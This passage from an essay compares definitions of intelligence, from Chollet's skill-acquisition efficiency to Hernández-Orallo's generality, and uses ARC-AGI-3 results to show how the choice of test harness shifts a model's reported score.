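and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks, called its scope.

Priors are how much of the solution the system contains at the start, and experience is the new, relevant information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution has to go beyond what was enough in training. Chollet measures all three by program length. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long. If the system's built-in knowledge supplies 20 of those bits, its priors are 0.2. If writing the solution still takes another 60 bits, given the system and the shortest program that did perfectly in training, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6.

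Suppose two systems reach the same skill with the same priors (0.2) and difficulty (0.6), but one has experience of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Before multiplying by value and skill, the first gets 0.6/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5 and the second 0.6/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. A system that already stores the products up to 12 × 12 would get almost nothing for multiplying those numbers, since its solution requires hardly any generalisation.

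Chollet argues that intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks, so he doesn't try to cover every environment. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can climb a mountain or play basketball, but would be helpless on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but bad at finding the longest one. He recommends a scope of tasks relevant to human life, though he calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". His definition therefore needs a list of tasks with weights.

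It also needs a second list, because a fair comparison of people and machines has to assume some common starting knowledge. Chollet takes four kinds of innate knowledge from developmental psychology: objects and how they move, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. He admits that psychologists haven't established the exact set. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) quotes two psychologists who suggest there may be a fifth kind, about social partners.

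However, this list covers what a test may assume, not what intelligence consists of. If psychologists confirm the fifth system, test designers will have to revise their tests, but Chollet's definition can stay as it is. With a component definition, adding an item changes what counts as intelligence, so a mistake in the list does more damage than a mistake in Chollet's.

Chollet's formula also depends on the choice of reference machine. Gurevich considers a task with a generalisation difficulty of 1/100 and switches to a language in which every program is a million bits longer. The difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, so a task that required almost no generalisation now appears to require nearly as much as possible. Gurevich doesn't think this matters much, because Chollet's approach doesn't really rest on the formalism. That seems fair, but then the formula can't settle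 a dispute about which of two systems is more intelligent.

### What counts as the system?

Chollet's ideas led to the ARC-AGI tests. The current one, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

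The difference comes from the harness, the program that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but that explains very little of the gap:

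| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Whether GPT-6 Astra can play these games nearly perfectly depends on whether its preserved reasoning counts as part of the system. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers' models under the same conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But the people in its tests, who had no scratch pad, could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so taking a model's reasoning away between moves gives it a handicap that they didn't have.

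OpenAI had argued for the wider boundary in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but that doesn't make the wider boundary wrong. It is a mistake, though, to compare scores measured under different boundaries. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness.

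The test also measures efficiency. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, which is impressive evidence that it learns new games from little experience. But Chollet's formula also divides by priors, and he says that systems with more built-in knowledge than a test assumes shouldn't take that test. Astra's training gave it far more than the four kinds of innate knowledge this test assumes, so the result doesn't measure its intelligence as his formula defines it.

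It isn't even clear whether the intelligent system is the trained model or the process that trained it. In Chollet's example of a neural network that learns one game, the training process is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only a "skill program" that it produces. By analogy, the intelligence behind Astra might belong to OpenAI's training process. But Astra works out unfamiliar games by itself, so it seems more natural to call the finished model an intelligent system with enormous priors. What it learned in training would then count as prior knowledge rather than experience.

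### New goals and old skills

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, object that definitions like Gottfredson's only list examples of intelligence without giving a concept that covers them all. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perceptual and cognitive processes. Their definition of artificial intelligence is the same, except that the system uses computational algorithms. They require the goal to be novel in order to separate intelligence from expertise, which comes from practice. "Maximal" refers to what someone can do at their best, since people who score well on tests don't always use their ability in daily life. Defining intelligence by best performance would also be a reason to prefer Astra's higher score.

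But there are many novel goals, such as opening an unfamiliar lock, proving a theorem or consoling a stranger. Gignac and Szodorai require intelligence to be measured with standardised tasks that have objectively correct answers, which probably excludes consoling a stranger. Someone still has to choose among the remaining tasks, so measuring intelligence still requires a list of tasks.

Novelty is also a matter of degree. A chess position can be new to a player who has seen thousands like it. A strict novelty requirement would exclude vocabulary tests, which have some of the highest loadings on g. Gignac and Szodorai themselves use a question about the meaning of "ambiguous" to illustrate objective scoring, but most people who answer it correctly have seen the word before.

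They also criticize Chollet's definition as too narrow, saying that learning is only one of many subdimensions of intelligence. This objection presupposes some list of the other subdimensions.

In 1984 the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys defined intelligence as a person's whole repertoire, at a given time, of skills, knowledge and tendencies to learn and generalise that are "considered intellectual in nature". This definition includes what people have already learned, so a memorised multiplication table would be a small part of someone's intelligence, whereas Chollet would give almost no credit for it.

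Test designers can sample tasks from a repertoire without deciding whether each one requires memory, reasoning or some other function. But they need to know what is in the repertoire, and they can't tell from the phrase "considered intellectual in nature" whether to include reading a map, repairing a bicycle or calming a baby. They also have to decide how to count skills, because arithmetic could dominate the test if the multiplication table counts as 144 skills rather than one.

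### Generality as an even performance

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo approached the problem by measuring how difficult tasks are. In his C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, people or machines complete sequences of letters, each graded by a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m. In every question, one answer is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. This is an improvement, but only for puzzles chosen to have that property.

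Hernández-Orallo later proposed measuring generality separately from capability. He considers a system general if it succeeds at all kinds of tasks up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. Suppose a test has ten tasks at each of ten levels. One system solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it. Another solves half the tasks at every level, because it can do all the numerical tasks but none of the verbal ones. Both solve 50 tasks, but the first is more general because its failures are spread less widely across levels of difficulty. Unlike g, this measure can be calculated for a single system without comparing that system with a population.

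This captures something that a total score misses, without naming any functions, but it requires a scale of difficulty. A small child can recognise a dog, while hardly anyone can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head. If we measure difficulty by how many people fail, a system that recognises dogs but can't multiply has passed an easy task and failed a hard one, as a general system would. If we measure difficulty by the length of the program needed, multiplication is the easy task, and the same system looks specialised. The choice of tasks also matters, since a pocket calculator would be perfectly general on a test that contained only arithmetic.

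### Finding the fault

When an assistant gives outdated answers about company rules, a component list can help an engineer find out whether the assistant failed to learn a new rule or learned it and then forgot it. Under universal intelligence, both faults only lower the reward. Chollet's basic formula tests a skill program fixed at the end of training, so it might not detect the forgetting, though he says the framework could cover continuous learning. Under Humphreys's definition, the rule is missing from the repertoire in either case.

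Each definition has some advantage over a component list, but its score leaves out something an engineer might need:

| Definition | Advantage over a component list | What the score doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Applies to any agent without using human categories | Which environments defeat the agent, and why |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Discounts skill bought with built-in knowledge or data | Why a system learns slowly |
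| Success at novel goals | Separates intelligence from practice | Which step towards the goal failed |
| Repertoire of skills | Needs no boundaries between functions | Whether the system could acquire a missing skill |
| Generality | Exposes uneven performance without naming functions | Which kinds of task cause the unevenness |

Researchers tend to return to lists of functions to recover this information. ARC Prize defines AGI without a list of functions, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But it describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of four components: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

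Legg and Hutter do something similar when they illustrate their formula. One of their environments rewards an agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time, so an agent that can't take account of its previous action does badly. In another, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. A short-sighted agent stays at the bottom. An evaluator could use the first environment to test memory and the second to test planning, but would then need to decide which functions to test and which environments to use for each.

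The slide has the same problem as the Tower of Hanoi. The agent can't see where it is, so it has to remember that it has just climbed in order to connect the climb with the reward that follows. If it stays at the bottom, the fault could be in its planning or its memory.
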